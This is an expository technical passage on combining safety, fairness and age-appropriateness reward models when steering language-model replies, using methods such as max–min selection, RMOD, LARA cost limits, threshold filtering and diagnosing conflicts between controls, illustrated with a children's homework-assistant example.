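The problem arises only when controls conflict. In one test in *Harmony Harness* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software around AI agents, the frontier had only two members in the early rounds, and by the last round a single version was best on both objectives. Candidate soup recipes are probably similar, since the best one is likely to be safe, fair and suitable for a child. A weighted sum is most likely to miss a good compromise on questions like the homework one.

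### Choosing by the lowest score

The max–min rule takes each reply's lowest score across the controls and picks the reply for which that score is highest. In the three-candidate example it picks the balanced reply. Here it is with the normalised scores from the homework example:

| Reply | Safety | Fairness | Age | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: graphic account | −1.41 | 1.10 | −1.26 | −1.41 |
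| B: plain account | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| C: refusal | 1.41 | −1.46 | 1.26 | −1.46 |
| D: stereotype | 0.00 | −0.37 | −0.63 | −0.63 |

The plain account wins by 0.63, compared with 0.05 under equal weights. The refusal comes last because its high safety score can't make up for its low fairness score. Removing the graphic account and normalising again put the refusal ahead under equal weights, but here the plain account stays first.

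The rule can also have weights. Tchebycheff scalarization, which the survey describes, measures how far each reply falls short of an ideal score on every control, multiplies each shortfall by the control's weight, and picks the reply whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the three-candidate example, with an ideal score of 1 on both controls, this selects the balanced reply for any weight on age between about 0.36 and 0.64. Varying the weights can reach the whole frontier, including the parts that curve inwards. According to the survey, taking a maximum makes training slow because the objective isn't smooth, but this hardly matters when a system is only comparing a few candidates.

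### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding

Son and colleagues build the idea into block-by-block generation. Their method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding or RMOD, is the one that recalculates the weights for every block at little cost in speed. It treats the choice of the next block as a game between two players. One chooses a policy π, a probability distribution over possible blocks, and the other chooses the weights that make this policy look worst:

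max over π, min over w: λ · Σₖ w_k V_k(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

V_k(π) is the average value for control k of blocks drawn from π, and λ corresponds to 1/β. For any policy, the worst weights put all the weight on the control with the lowest average value. The policy player's objective is therefore to raise the lowest average without moving too far from the base model.

Solving this directly would mean searching over all possible distributions of blocks. But the objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so by the minimax theorem the players can move in the opposite order without changing the result. Once the weights are fixed, the best policy is the familiar tilted one, π_ref(z) · exp(λ · Σₖ w_k V_k(z)) / Z(w), where z is a block. Putting that policy back into the objective leaves only log Z(w). The worst-case weights are therefore the ones that minimise:

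log E[exp(λ · Σₖ w_k V_k(z))], with z drawn from π_ref

This is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is global, and with three controls there are only two free numbers. Its slope with respect to w_k is λ times the average value of control k under the tilted policy. At the minimum, therefore, all controls with positive weight have the same average value, and any control with zero weight has an average at least as high.

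The algorithm repeats these steps for each block:

1. The base model writes several candidate blocks.
2. A value function for each control scores every block.
3. The software starts from equal weights and adjusts them in a limited number of small steps, using the candidates to estimate the function above.
4. It appends the block with the highest weighted sum under the final weights.

As a shortcut, RMOD's last step compares the blocks' weighted totals instead of their lowest scores, which can change the result. In the three-candidate example, with all three equally likely, the worst-case weights are 0.5 and 0.5 by symmetry. The two extreme replies then total 0.5 each and the balanced one 0.45, so RMOD picks an extreme reply.

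The homework example behaves similarly if we treat the four replies as the candidate blocks, use their normalised scores as the values, and set λ to 2. The exact worst-case weights are then 0.65 on safety, 0.35 on fairness and 0 on age. Sampling from the tilted policy would give the plain account 49 per cent of the time and the refusal 22 per cent. But the refusal has the highest weighted sum, 0.41 against 0.26, so the shortcut selects it every time. Stopping the adjustment early, while the weights were still nearly equal, would select the plain account.

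Son and colleagues report that a small λ keeps the weights nearly equal, which makes RMOD behave like ordinary controlled decoding, while a large λ concentrates them on the worst control. This probably reflects the algorithm more than the max–min game. In the homework example, the exact solution instead puts all the weight on safety as λ approaches zero, because the policy can hardly change and safety has the lowest average under the base model. But the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes smaller steps as λ shrinks, so with a small λ the weights barely change.

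### How well RMOD works

The main test used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 1,024 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. RMOD chose among 16 candidates for each block of 16 tokens. GPT-4o graded each reply for the two qualities in separate requests. A reply won if its lower grade was higher than the lower grade of the unsteered model's reply.

RMOD won 59.1 per cent of the time and controlled decoding with equal weights won 57.6 per cent. The gap is about 15 prompts, which could easily be chance. Two models retrained on both rewards won 54.6 and 52.8 per cent. Son and colleagues also trained the base model to imitate RMOD's replies, and the resulting model won 57.9 per cent without any search during generation.

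The gain looks larger when measured with the reward models. The lower reward averaged 1.27 for RMOD and 1.12 for equal weights. But the value functions were trained to predict those same rewards, so the larger gain mainly shows that the search worked as intended.

One of the paper's examples is the prompt "What do you think is the ugliest part of your body?" With equal weights, the model explains that it has no body and talks about inner beauty, which scores 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's reply adds a list of points about body image and suggests where to find support, and it scores 1.41 and 1.15. This raises the lower score a lot, but it also raises the sum from 1.54 to 2.56. An equal-weight system would therefore also have ranked this reply higher if it had generated it.

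With five controls on a second dataset, equal weights improved the other scores but made safety worse, and RMOD raised the lowest score more at four of the five block sizes tried. Son and colleagues then removed safety, which left controls that mostly agreed. RMOD still had the higher average on every control, and they conclude that it is useful even when the controls don't conflict.

The largest test used ValuePrism, a dataset of situations linked to human values. The model commented on each situation in one sentence, and another model scored how well the comment supported values such as autonomy, compassion and the right to life. As Son and colleagues increased the number of values to ten, the lowest score fell for both RMOD and equal weights, but RMOD stayed ahead throughout. The score fell partly because the lowest of ten scores can't be higher than the lowest of any two of them. Some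 values were also harder to satisfy. When Son and colleagues added the values in reverse order, the lowest score with two values was already worse than in the original order.

### Objections to the max–min rule

The max–min rule compares a safety score directly with a fairness score, so adding a constant to one reward model's scores can change which reply it picks. Adding a constant never changes which reply has the highest weighted sum. With the raw scores in the homework example, the plain account wins with a lowest score of 0.2. If the fairness model scored every reply 5 points lower, fairness would be the lowest score for every reply, and the rule would pick the graphic account because it has the best fairness score. Batch normalisation removes the arbitrary constant, though the winner may still be a bad reply.

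Even on a common scale, one faulty reward model can determine the result, because the others have no effect whenever its score is the lowest. Son and colleagues tested the literal max–min rule on complete replies, without value functions, and compared it with three other ways of choosing. The table gives each method's win rate on the same GPT-4o test.

| Rule | 2 replies | 4 replies | 8 replies | 16 replies |
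|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max–min | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| Equal weights | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Harmlessness only | 52.3 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 54.9 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.5 |

Max–min did worse than equal weights at every size, and by more than 4 points with 16 replies. Son and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model, which also did badly on its own. The helpfulness model alone had a win rate of 58.5 per cent, nearly as high as RMOD's. In this experiment, having one reliable score mattered more than the rule for combining two. Equal weights limited the damage because the helpfulness score always counted for half. An operator who has trusted labels for some replies can use them to learn lower weights for unreliable models, though not with the plain max–min rule, which has no weights.

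The rule also ignores the size of losses on the other controls. It ranks a reply that scores 0.31 on all three controls above one that scores 0.30 on safety and 0.90 on the other two. The difference of 0.01 is probably smaller than the safety model's error, while the losses on fairness and age are large. Adding a small share of the average to the lowest score prevents such choices. With a tenth of the average added, the first reply gets 0.34 and the second 0.37, so the system picks the second.

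## Treating some controls as requirements with thresholds

A weighted sum and the max–min rule can both reward extra safety in a reply that is already safe enough. A homework assistant's answer has to be safe for a 12-year-old, but once it is, the operator may value a clearer explanation more than further safety. A weighted sum also lets high helpfulness make up for low safety, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a constraint on safety the safer choice.

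A threshold is a minimum score that a reply must reach. A reply that scores below it is rejected, whatever its other scores, and a reply that reaches it gains nothing from scoring higher. Suppose the operator of the homework assistant sets a threshold of zero on each of the three raw scores. The graphic account fails on safety and age, the refusal fails on fairness, and the reply with the stereotype fails on fairness and age. Only the plain account passes all three. The refusal's safety score of 4 gives it no advantage over the plain account's 1, because both meet the safety threshold.

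Sampling more candidates now helps the child. The plain account appears among four candidates 76 per cent of the time and among 20 candidates 99.9 per cent of the time. With the weighted sum of raw scores, a larger sample made a refusal more likely.

All this assumes that zero is a meaningful cutoff on each scale. Even a cost model trained on safety labels may not have one. Pandit and colleagues ran the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled replies, and it flagged all 534 unsafe replies but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A system that used that model's zero as its threshold would reject about nine in ten safe replies. Their own cost model, trained on the same data, wrongly flagged 22 safe replies and missed eight unsafe ones.

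These results are hard to reconcile with the 95.6 per cent accuracy that BeaverTails reports for a similar cost model. A shifted zero would produce this pattern, because a model can rank replies sensibly and still put nearly all of them on the wrong side of the threshold. An operator should therefore check the threshold against labelled replies before relying on it.

### A limit on average cost

Chittepu and colleagues turn a limit on harm into a penalty that the usual procedures can use. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation or LARA, has one reward r to maximise and one cost c, where a high cost means a harmful reply. It looks for the distribution π that solves:

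maximise E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E_π[c] ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit on the average cost, taken over prompts as well as replies. To bring the limit into the objective, LARA charges λ for every point by which the average cost exceeds τ, where λ is zero or more:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ(E_π[c] − τ) = E_π[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λτ

The last term doesn't depend on π. The rest is the familiar objective J with r − λc in place of r, so tilting solves it:

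π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β)

Suppose some λ brings the average cost of π_λ to exactly τ, so the charge for π_λ is zero. For any other distribution within the limit, the charge is zero or negative, so including it cannot lower that distribution's score. π_λ still scores at least as high with the charge included, so no distribution that meets the limit can beat π_λ on the original objective.

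Finding this λ is easy because the average cost never rises as λ rises. Increasing λ by a small amount δ multiplies the probability of a reply with cost c by exp(−δc/β) before rescaling, which moves probability from replies with above-average cost to those with below-average cost. For a single prompt, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among the replies, which can't be negative, divided by β.

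LARA can therefore use a binary search:

1. The base model writes several replies to each of a set of calibration prompts, and the reward and cost models score them all.
2. The software computes the average cost with λ at zero. If this already meets the limit, the system needs no penalty.
3. Otherwise, the software tries the midpoint of a range from zero to some maximum. It weights each prompt's saved replies by exp((r − λc)/β) and computes the average cost again.
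4. If the average is above the limit, the software keeps the upper half of the range, and if not, the lower half. It then repeats step 3 on what remains.

Twenty rounds narrow the range to about a millionth of its original width, and the base model doesn't have to write anything new.

In the homework example, let the cost be the negative of the safety score, let the reward be the sum of the fairness and age scores, and set β to 0.5. The values in the table are calculated as if the homework prompt were the only one.

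| λ | Average cost | Graphic account | Plain account | Refusal | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.41 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.13 | −2.00 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | −3.51 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.01 |

With a limit of 0, λ stays at zero, so the safety scores have no effect and the child usually gets the plain account. A limit of −2 nearly doubles the chance of a refusal. An operator who sets the limit stricter than necessary brings back the problem the threshold was meant to solve.

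### How well LARA's limit held

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. Because real users' prompts may differ from the calibration prompts, they chose λ cautiously. They resampled the calibration set 10,000 times, found the best λ for each resample, and used the value that 97.5 per cent of the results fell below. The whole calculation took about two minutes.

They then tried a series of limits on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, generating 20 replies to each prompt and picking the one with the highest r − λc.

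| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The constraint held at every limit the model could meet. The average was usually about 0.13 below the limit, probably because λ was chosen cautiously. λ rises tenfold as the limit tightens from −4.25 to −4.50, and at λ = 17.37 the reward hardly influences the choice. A very large λ is a useful warning that the limit is close to the best the base model can do.

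Meeting the cost limit does not show that the replies were safe. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, so its zero is arbitrary. In the main experiments, they set the limit at −4 for the Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model because the Llama model's replies already had a low average cost and Qwen's did not. The limits therefore reflect the costs each model could reach rather than what a parent or regulator would accept.

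With no penalty, best-of-20 returned highly harmful replies. A λ of 0.6 gave the best balance, and raising it to 2 made replies less helpful and only slightly less harmful. Even with the calibrated penalty, best-of-20 didn't match Safe RLHF, which retrains the model under the same kind of constraint. The evidence for LARA also depends on the grader, since GPT-4o-mini's grades barely changed with λ.

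### Thresholds on several rewards

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) extends the idea to several thresholds. It starts from Herbert Simon's theory that people often "satisfice", pursuing one main goal and settling for good enough on the others. Its method, SITAlign, maximises a primary reward such as helpfulness and sets a minimum for each secondary reward.

SITAlign works token by token. For each candidate token z, it estimates Q_k(z), the score that the finished reply will get on reward k if z comes next. It then draws the next token from:

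π(z) ∝ π_ref(z) · exp((Q₁(z) + λ₂Q₂(z) + … + λ_K Q_K(z))/β)

Q₁ belongs to the primary reward, and each λ_k is a multiplier for one threshold. LARA fixes one λ in advance for every prompt, while SITAlign estimates new multipliers at every token. If the candidates for a soup recipe comfortably meet the safety threshold, the safety multiplier is zero, and safety has no effect on the choice.

Solving for the exact multipliers at each token would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation that has a direct solution. With a single threshold τ, the approximation gives:

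λ = max(0, β · (τ − m)/v)

Here m and v are the mean and variance of Q₂ over the next token, before any penalty. If the mean is 0.2 below the threshold, the variance is 0.1 and β is 0.5, then λ is 1. The approximation is most accurate for small multipliers, so it is least reliable when the base model is far from meeting the threshold. Estimating the Q values also takes a lot of compute, because SITAlign samples complete replies from each candidate token.

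The SITAlign paper first tested whether a threshold makes sense for harmlessness. Zephyr-7B answered prompts from a safety dataset, and a reward model's scores were used to sort the answers into six equal bands between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the replies scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. But each band seems to have held only 20 replies, so that figure would rest on about 40. And if up to one in ten of those replies is harmful, −12 is a lenient threshold for a children's product.

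In the main experiment, GPT-4 compared each method's replies with those of a baseline model. A method's win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which it did at least as well as the baseline. With harmlessness as the secondary reward, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher than that of multi-objective decoding (MOD), which mixes models tuned for single controls. When humour replaced harmlessness, the gain was about 10 per cent.

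However, MOD scored higher on the secondary rewards. The SITAlign team had set each threshold to give a win-tie rate of 50 per cent, and SITAlign did not optimise beyond it, while MOD did. Part of SITAlign's gain in helpfulness therefore comes from requiring less harmlessness, and MOD with a lower weight on harmlessness might have closed some of the gap. The team's experiment with raising the thresholds step by step is better evidence for using them. The secondary reward's win-tie rate rose slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness kept falling as the threshold became stricter.

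Each test used only one threshold, although the method allows several, so there is no direct evidence yet that the approximation works for safety, fairness and age-appropriateness together.

### Average limits and limits on each reply

A system can meet a limit on average cost even when many of its replies are harmful. If a positive cost means harm, and half the replies have a cost of −2 and the other half a cost of +1, the average is −0.5, which meets a limit of 0. LARA's average also runs over prompts, so harmless replies to some prompts can offset harmful replies to others. For example, ninety-nine recipes with a cost of −5 and one dangerous answer with a cost of +8 average −4.87, well within a limit of −4. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the average can miss rare but severe failures. SITAlign has a similar weakness because its thresholds apply to the average over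 possible next tokens, so it can meet them and still sample a bad token.

For an operator answering to parents, the limit should usually apply to each reply. With complete candidates this is simple, since the system can discard any reply over the limit and choose among the rest. Pandit and colleagues use a softer version, in which best-of-N picks the reply with the highest value of:

r − λ · max(c − τ, 0)

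The penalty applies only above the limit. Under LARA's r − λc, lowering a reply's cost from −1 to −4 raises its score by 3λ, but with this penalty and a limit of 0, the same change adds nothing. If all rewards lie between −R and R, a reply that exceeds the limit by more than 2R/λ can never outscore one that meets it. A large λ therefore works almost like a strict filter, as long as at least one candidate meets the limit.

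When Pandit and colleagues retrained a model with λ at 30, every reply met the limit, but many became much less helpful, including replies that were already safe. A large λ is less risky in a system that only chooses among finished replies, because a reply under the limit receives no penalty however large λ is. Such a system loses good replies only when the cost model wrongly scores them as over the limit.

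The cost model's accuracy probably matters more than the form of the penalty. In another training experiment, human reviewers judged 64.0 per cent of replies safe when both the penalty and the cost model came from Safe RLHF. Changing only the penalty raised this to 70.3 per cent, and changing the cost model as well raised it to 93.6 per cent.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies a limit to each reply while the model is still writing it. Its system, InferenceGuard, gives every reply a safety budget and subtracts the safety cost of each new piece of text. Costs can't be negative, so a harmless opening can't offset a harmful ending. If a continuation exhausts the budget, the system gives it a very large penalty.

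Ji, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the best policy under this rule stays within budget with probability one, provided that some policy can. In tests, 91.04 per cent of replies were safe with Alpaca-7B as the base model and 100 per cent with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. The Alpaca result is consistent with the proof, which covers only the best policy. A real system may not find that policy because it searches a limited number of continuations using a trained network's estimates.

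### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

Einbinder and colleagues use a threshold on the value function instead of a budget. Their value V is the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the base model continues from the current text. Value-filtered decoding forbids any token that would bring V below a threshold τ, and rescales the probabilities of the others:

π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ∝ π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) if V(x, y₁ … yₜ) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

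The filter's next-token distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that avoids forbidden tokens. When every candidate token is safe, the filter leaves the probabilities unchanged, while tilting still changes them if the candidates' values differ.

The software draws one token from the base model and keeps it if it passes the filter. If it fails, the software draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If no token fails, the reply is exactly what the base model would have produced.

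The filter can still interrupt a reply that would have turned out fine, such as one that states a Nazi claim just before correcting it. Einbinder and colleagues call this an unnecessary intervention and prove a limit on how often it happens. Let p be the base model's probability of writing a safe reply to a prompt. Among the replies that end up safe, the share in which V ever falls below τ is at most:

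τ/(1 − τ) · (1 − p)/p

For a mix of prompts, the limit uses the average of (1 − p)/p over the safe replies. When p is 0.9, the limit is 4.8 per cent with a threshold of 0.3 and 11 per cent with a threshold of 0.5. When p is 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 gives a limit of 100 per cent, which provides no protection.

The proof uses the odds that the reply will be unsafe, (1 − V)/V, divided by their starting value, (1 − p)/p. Among replies that end safely, this ratio starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches a number a is therefore at most 1/a. V can fall below τ only if the ratio exceeds (1 − τ)/τ · p/(1 − p), so the bound is one divided by that number.

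A real system has only an estimate of V, so the bound may fail. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data. They take safe replies that the base model wrote to held-out prompts and record the lowest estimated value in each. They then set the threshold as high as they can while keeping the share of these replies that dip below it slightly under α. If future prompts resemble the held-out ones, the probability of altering a safe reply is at most α, however poor the estimates are. But poor estimates force a lower threshold, which lets more harmful replies through.

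The guarantee therefore protects good replies but does not limit harmful ones. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a dataset where 84 per cent of its unfiltered replies were harmless.

| α | Harmless | Helpful | Replies left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
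| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

At 5 per cent, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. Reaching 93.5 per cent meant changing more than half the replies, although only 16 per cent were originally harmful. The three methods in the comparison did worse, changing every reply. The fall in helpfulness is partly intended, because the judge model scored compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

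The filter was also less sensitive to errors than controlled decoding, because an error matters only when it moves a value across the threshold. The filter produced more harmless replies in 14 of 15 comparisons, which included tests with and without random noise added to the values. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods, and sometimes better. Its clearest advantage was that it stayed close to the base model's own text.

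An intervention can also make a reply less safe. In one of the paper's examples, the base model discourages a user who asks about making Molotov cocktails. The filter changes a single word in the refusal, and the model then begins to describe how to make them. The filter predicts at each token how the reply will turn out but doesn't check the finished reply, so an operator should score that too.

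### Stacking filters

Einbinder and colleagues tested a filter for safety alone, but suggest that a system could give each objective its own threshold. With three filters, a token is allowed only if it passes all of them, so even a token that belongs in a good reply is blocked if it fails one.

Suppose each filter wrongly alters 5 per cent of the replies that meet all three controls. If the filters all alter the same replies, the total share wrongly altered is still 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, it is 14.3 per cent, and if their errors never overlap, it is 15 per cent. An operator who wants to keep the total at or below 5 per cent, however much the errors overlap, could allow each filter a third of that, about 1.7 per cent. Each filter would then have a lower threshold and catch fewer bad replies.

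A safety filter calibrated to alter at most 5 per cent of all safe replies may alter a larger share of those that also meet the other controls. Suppose 90 replies in 100 are safe but only 60 meet all three controls. Five per cent of the safe replies is 4.5, and if these all fall among the 60, the filter alters 7.5 per cent of them. The operator should therefore calibrate every filter on replies that meet all the controls.

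Einbinder and colleagues also suggest using a single setting to move all the thresholds together. The operator would tighten them step by step, measuring the share of good replies that at least one filter would alter, and stop before that share passed 5 per cent. A reply that several filters would alter counts only once, so the thresholds can be stricter than when the operator splits the 5 per cent allowance equally among the filters.

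The threshold for each control also has to be higher than the overall probability the operator wants to guarantee. If each of three value functions correctly gives a 90 per cent chance of meeting its control, the chance of meeting all three could be as low as 70 per cent. To guarantee 90 per cent overall, each value would have to be about 97 per cent. A single value function could predict the joint outcome directly, but the operator would have to retrain it whenever a control was added or removed.

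### When no candidate qualifies

In the homework example, raising the age threshold from 0 to 0.8 leaves no reply that passes every threshold. The plain account scores 0.5 for age, and the refusal scores 1.0 but fails on fairness. Sampling can also fail to find an acceptable token partway through a reply. If tokens with a combined probability of 2 per cent pass every filter, 40 draws will include none of them 45 per cent of the time.

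When every sampled token fails the threshold, Einbinder and colleagues' software uses the one with the highest value. This fallback was rare at moderate settings, but its rate was 68 per cent on one dataset with α at 85 per cent. The fallback lets generation continue, but it makes the threshold closer to a preference than a requirement, because the software sets the threshold aside whenever it is hard to meet.

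The system can instead sample more replies, which works if good ones are uncommon but possible. If 1 per cent of the base model's replies qualify, there is still a 37 per cent chance that another 100 attempts will all fail, so the system needs a limit on attempts. If the model can't write a qualifying reply, more attempts are useless. Changing the instructions may help more, for example by telling the model that the user is 12. Stating the age greatly improved replies to children in Arif and colleagues' tests.

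The operator can also relax thresholds in a fixed order of priority. Suppose it never relaxes safety. If it relaxes fairness next, the refusal qualifies, but if it relaxes age-appropriateness first, the child gets the plain account. The scores are the same in both cases, so the operator's ranking of fairness and age-appropriateness determines what the child reads. Choosing the order in advance also prevents the system from relaxing whichever threshold is closest to being met on an arbitrary scale.

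A strict order of priority works badly on raw scores. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes lexicographic objectives, under which even a tiny gain on the first priority outweighs any gain on the second. With safety first, the refusal's safety score of 4 beats the plain account's 1, and fairness and age-appropriateness matter only when safety scores tie exactly. Priorities make more sense applied to whether a reply meets a threshold.

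*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a rule of this kind to label training pairs. The rule selects the more helpful reply if both are harmless, and the more harmless one otherwise. In the homework example, a version of the rule with fairness and age-appropriateness in place of helpfulness would treat the refusal and the plain account as equally safe, then compare them on those two controls.

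If no acceptable relaxation produces a candidate, the system can send a prepared reply that people have already checked against every control. This reply can do more than refuse. For the homework assistant, it could name a suitable children's history book and suggest asking a teacher. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training reward that is high only for replies that are both safe and helpful, and that counts a safe alternative or a redirection as helpful. An operator who uses this fallback should hold back the model's text until it has passed the checks, or the child may read part of an answer that is then rejected.

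## When controls conflict, and whether to train their reward models together

Relaxing a threshold lets the model reply to the user, but it doesn't explain why the controls disagreed. The right remedy depends on the cause. A biased reward model needs retraining, but retraining won't help if parents disagree about what a teenager should read.

### When the values conflict

If a 15-year-old asks the assistant how to use a condom, a safety control that counts disease and unwanted pregnancy as harms scores clear instructions higher, while an age control that penalises sexual detail scores them lower. Both reward models may be working as intended. Parents also disagree about whether teenagers should get such instructions, so a more accurate reward model would only reproduce their disagreement. The operator has to decide, perhaps by writing into the age control's rules that teenagers may have sexual-health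 information.

*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) describes empathy and truthfulness as another pair that often conflicts. If a student with failing grades asks about medical school, the most comforting answer may not be the most honest.

### When a reward model is biased

Suppose a student wants help with a short story whose characters speak African American English. The fairness control rewards leaving the dialogue as written. The safety model gives it a low score because its labellers mistook the dialect for rudeness, so the assistant rewrites the dialogue in standard English. The dialogue was safe, so the conflict comes from the labelling error rather than from a real conflict between safety and fairness.

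Reward models can also react to the mere mention of a group, as Hall and colleagues' fairness model did, or to alarming words, as the Safe RLHF cost model did. Either fault could make the controls appear to conflict over an honest history lesson when they don't.

### When two controls count the same fault

The harm categories in BeaverTails include stereotypes, which a fairness control also covers. Let t measure how free a reply is of stereotypes, and s how free it is of other harms. If the safety score is s + 0.5t and the fairness score is t, weights of 1/3 on each give:

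(1/3)(s + 0.5t) + (1/3)t = 0.33s + 0.5t

Stereotypes now count for 1.5 times as much as the operator intended. Lowering the fairness weight to 1/6 would correct this, but the operator needs to know the 0.5 figure to work out that weight.

Double counting matters less under the max–min rule, because repeating a score doesn't change which score is lowest. It also matters less with thresholds, although two noisy tests for the same fault will reject more good replies than one.

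### When every control rewards refusing

If a child asks why the Nazis persecuted Jewish people, a refusal to answer contains nothing violent, stereotyped or too graphic. Three reward models that penalize only faults could all rank the refusal first, even though the child needs an explanation. Reweighting the models or using the max–min rule wouldn't change the result, because the controls already agree.

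*GenARM* gives an example in which a user asks for help posting a tweet that looks like the president's. A model trained only on harmlessness data rejected the request and offered nothing else. A frozen model guided by one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness also advised against impersonation, but suggested a parody account.

The remedy is to score usefulness as well. Banerjee and colleagues, who worry that refusals abandon people in distress, also changed the training data. They paired each of about 23,500 prompts with two safe replies, some of which were still refusals. Because both replies were safe, the reward model had to learn which was more empathetic or truthful.

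### Finding the cause

To find the cause of a conflict, an operator can sample perhaps 20 replies to each of a few hundred prompts and score them on every control. People then judge the same replies on each control separately and say whether each one answers the question. For each pair of controls, the operator compares the correlation between the scores with the correlation between the human judgments.

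To check whether two controls conflict, an operator should correlate their scores on replies from the base model without steering. Replies the system has already selected can show a conflict that doesn't exist. For example, if two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation is −0.47 among the half of the replies with the highest totals, because a reply with a low score on one control needs a high score on the other to be included. The operator should also calculate correlations within each prompt, since a dangerous question can lower every score at once.

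Correlations can't show whether a better reply was possible. For that, someone can try to write one and run it through the reward models.

| Cause | Scores on the two controls | Human judgments | The reply a person writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values conflict | Pull apart | Pull apart | Labellers can't agree that it meets both controls |
| Biased reward model | Pull apart | Agree or are unrelated | Labellers accept it, but one reward model doesn't |
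| Double counting | Agree closely | Agree less closely | Removing one fault raises both scores |
| All controls reward refusing | Agree, with refusals on top | Refusals don't answer the question | Labellers prefer it, but a refusal scores higher |
| Base model rarely writes a good reply | Pull apart | Pull apart | Labellers and reward models both accept it |

In the last case the controls are fine. The system needs more candidates, better instructions or a better base model.

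Human judgments are noisy too, so even a perfect reward model would not correlate perfectly with them. A sensible benchmark is how well the judgments of one half of the labellers predict those of the other half.

### Combining attributes that overlap or clash

Researchers on controlled text generation have directly tested how controls overlap and conflict, though with attributes such as tone and sentiment. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of combining a formal style with a child's tone. A child's tone is also informal, so a simple weighted combination loses some of the formality.

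Their attributes come from different prompts to one language model, with no reward models. The usual combination gives each candidate token x the total Σᵢ sᵢ · log pᵢ(x), where pᵢ is the token's probability under prompt i and sᵢ is that prompt's strength. Yang and colleagues multiply each term by another coefficient. In the version they tested, it is:

cᵢ = 1 + 1/σ(pᵢ(x)) = 2 + exp(−pᵢ(x))

The coefficient is 3 for a token with a probability near zero and 2.37 for one that is certain. The derivation starts by minimising a measure of overlap between the attributes, but each coefficient in the final formula depends only on its own attribute's probability, so it doesn't change with how much two attributes overlap. Its main effect is to widen the gap between likely and unlikely tokens.

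In one test, a Llama 2 model continued film reviews under two prompts. The first banned toxic language and specified a slightly negative tone, while the second specified a very positive one. The sentiment score averaged 0.556 over ten relative strengths, compared with 0.533 for the simple combination.

Yang and colleagues then changed "slightly negative" to "slightly positive", so that both prompts pushed the same way. A method that avoids double counting should gain little from this. Their method gained 0.19 percentage points on average and the simple combination gained 0.58, but the simple combination's change ranged from −0.76 to 1.24 points across the ten strengths, so the difference may be noise. Even the simple combination changed little when the overlap reversed direction, so there was little double counting to correct.

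Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, deal with conflicts by rewriting. Their system first multiplies the probabilities from language models tuned for single attributes, as multi-objective decoding does. Classifiers then score the text, and a language model turns the scores into instructions for a rewrite, such as adding humour while keeping the theme of courage. Each rewrite should reduce:

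E = Σᵢ αᵢ · |Cᵢ(x) − Tᵢ| + Σⱼ βⱼ · |Cⱼ(x) − Cⱼ(x_prev)|

Cᵢ(x) is the classifier's score for attribute i, Tᵢ is the target, x_prev is the previous draft, and α and β are weights. The first sum measures how far the text is from its targets. The second penalises changes to attributes the rewrite was meant to leave alone. The targets also limit double counting, because E goes up if a request for romance pushes love to 0.9 when its target is 0.7.

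Li and colleagues tested a conflicting pair of attributes, with targets of 0.7 for fear and 1.0 for joy, and an overlapping pair, with targets of 0.7 for both romance and love. The table gives the average distance from the targets and the average change in other attributes.

| Method | Clash: distance | Clash: side effects | Overlap: distance | Overlap: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted combination of models | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
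| Prompting | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| C3TG | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

A story can begin with fear and end with joy, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The test therefore resembles cases where a good reply exists but the model didn't write it on its first attempt. Rewriting suits those cases well. Without the rewriting phase, accuracy on one set of stories fell from 90.4 to 65.2 per cent.

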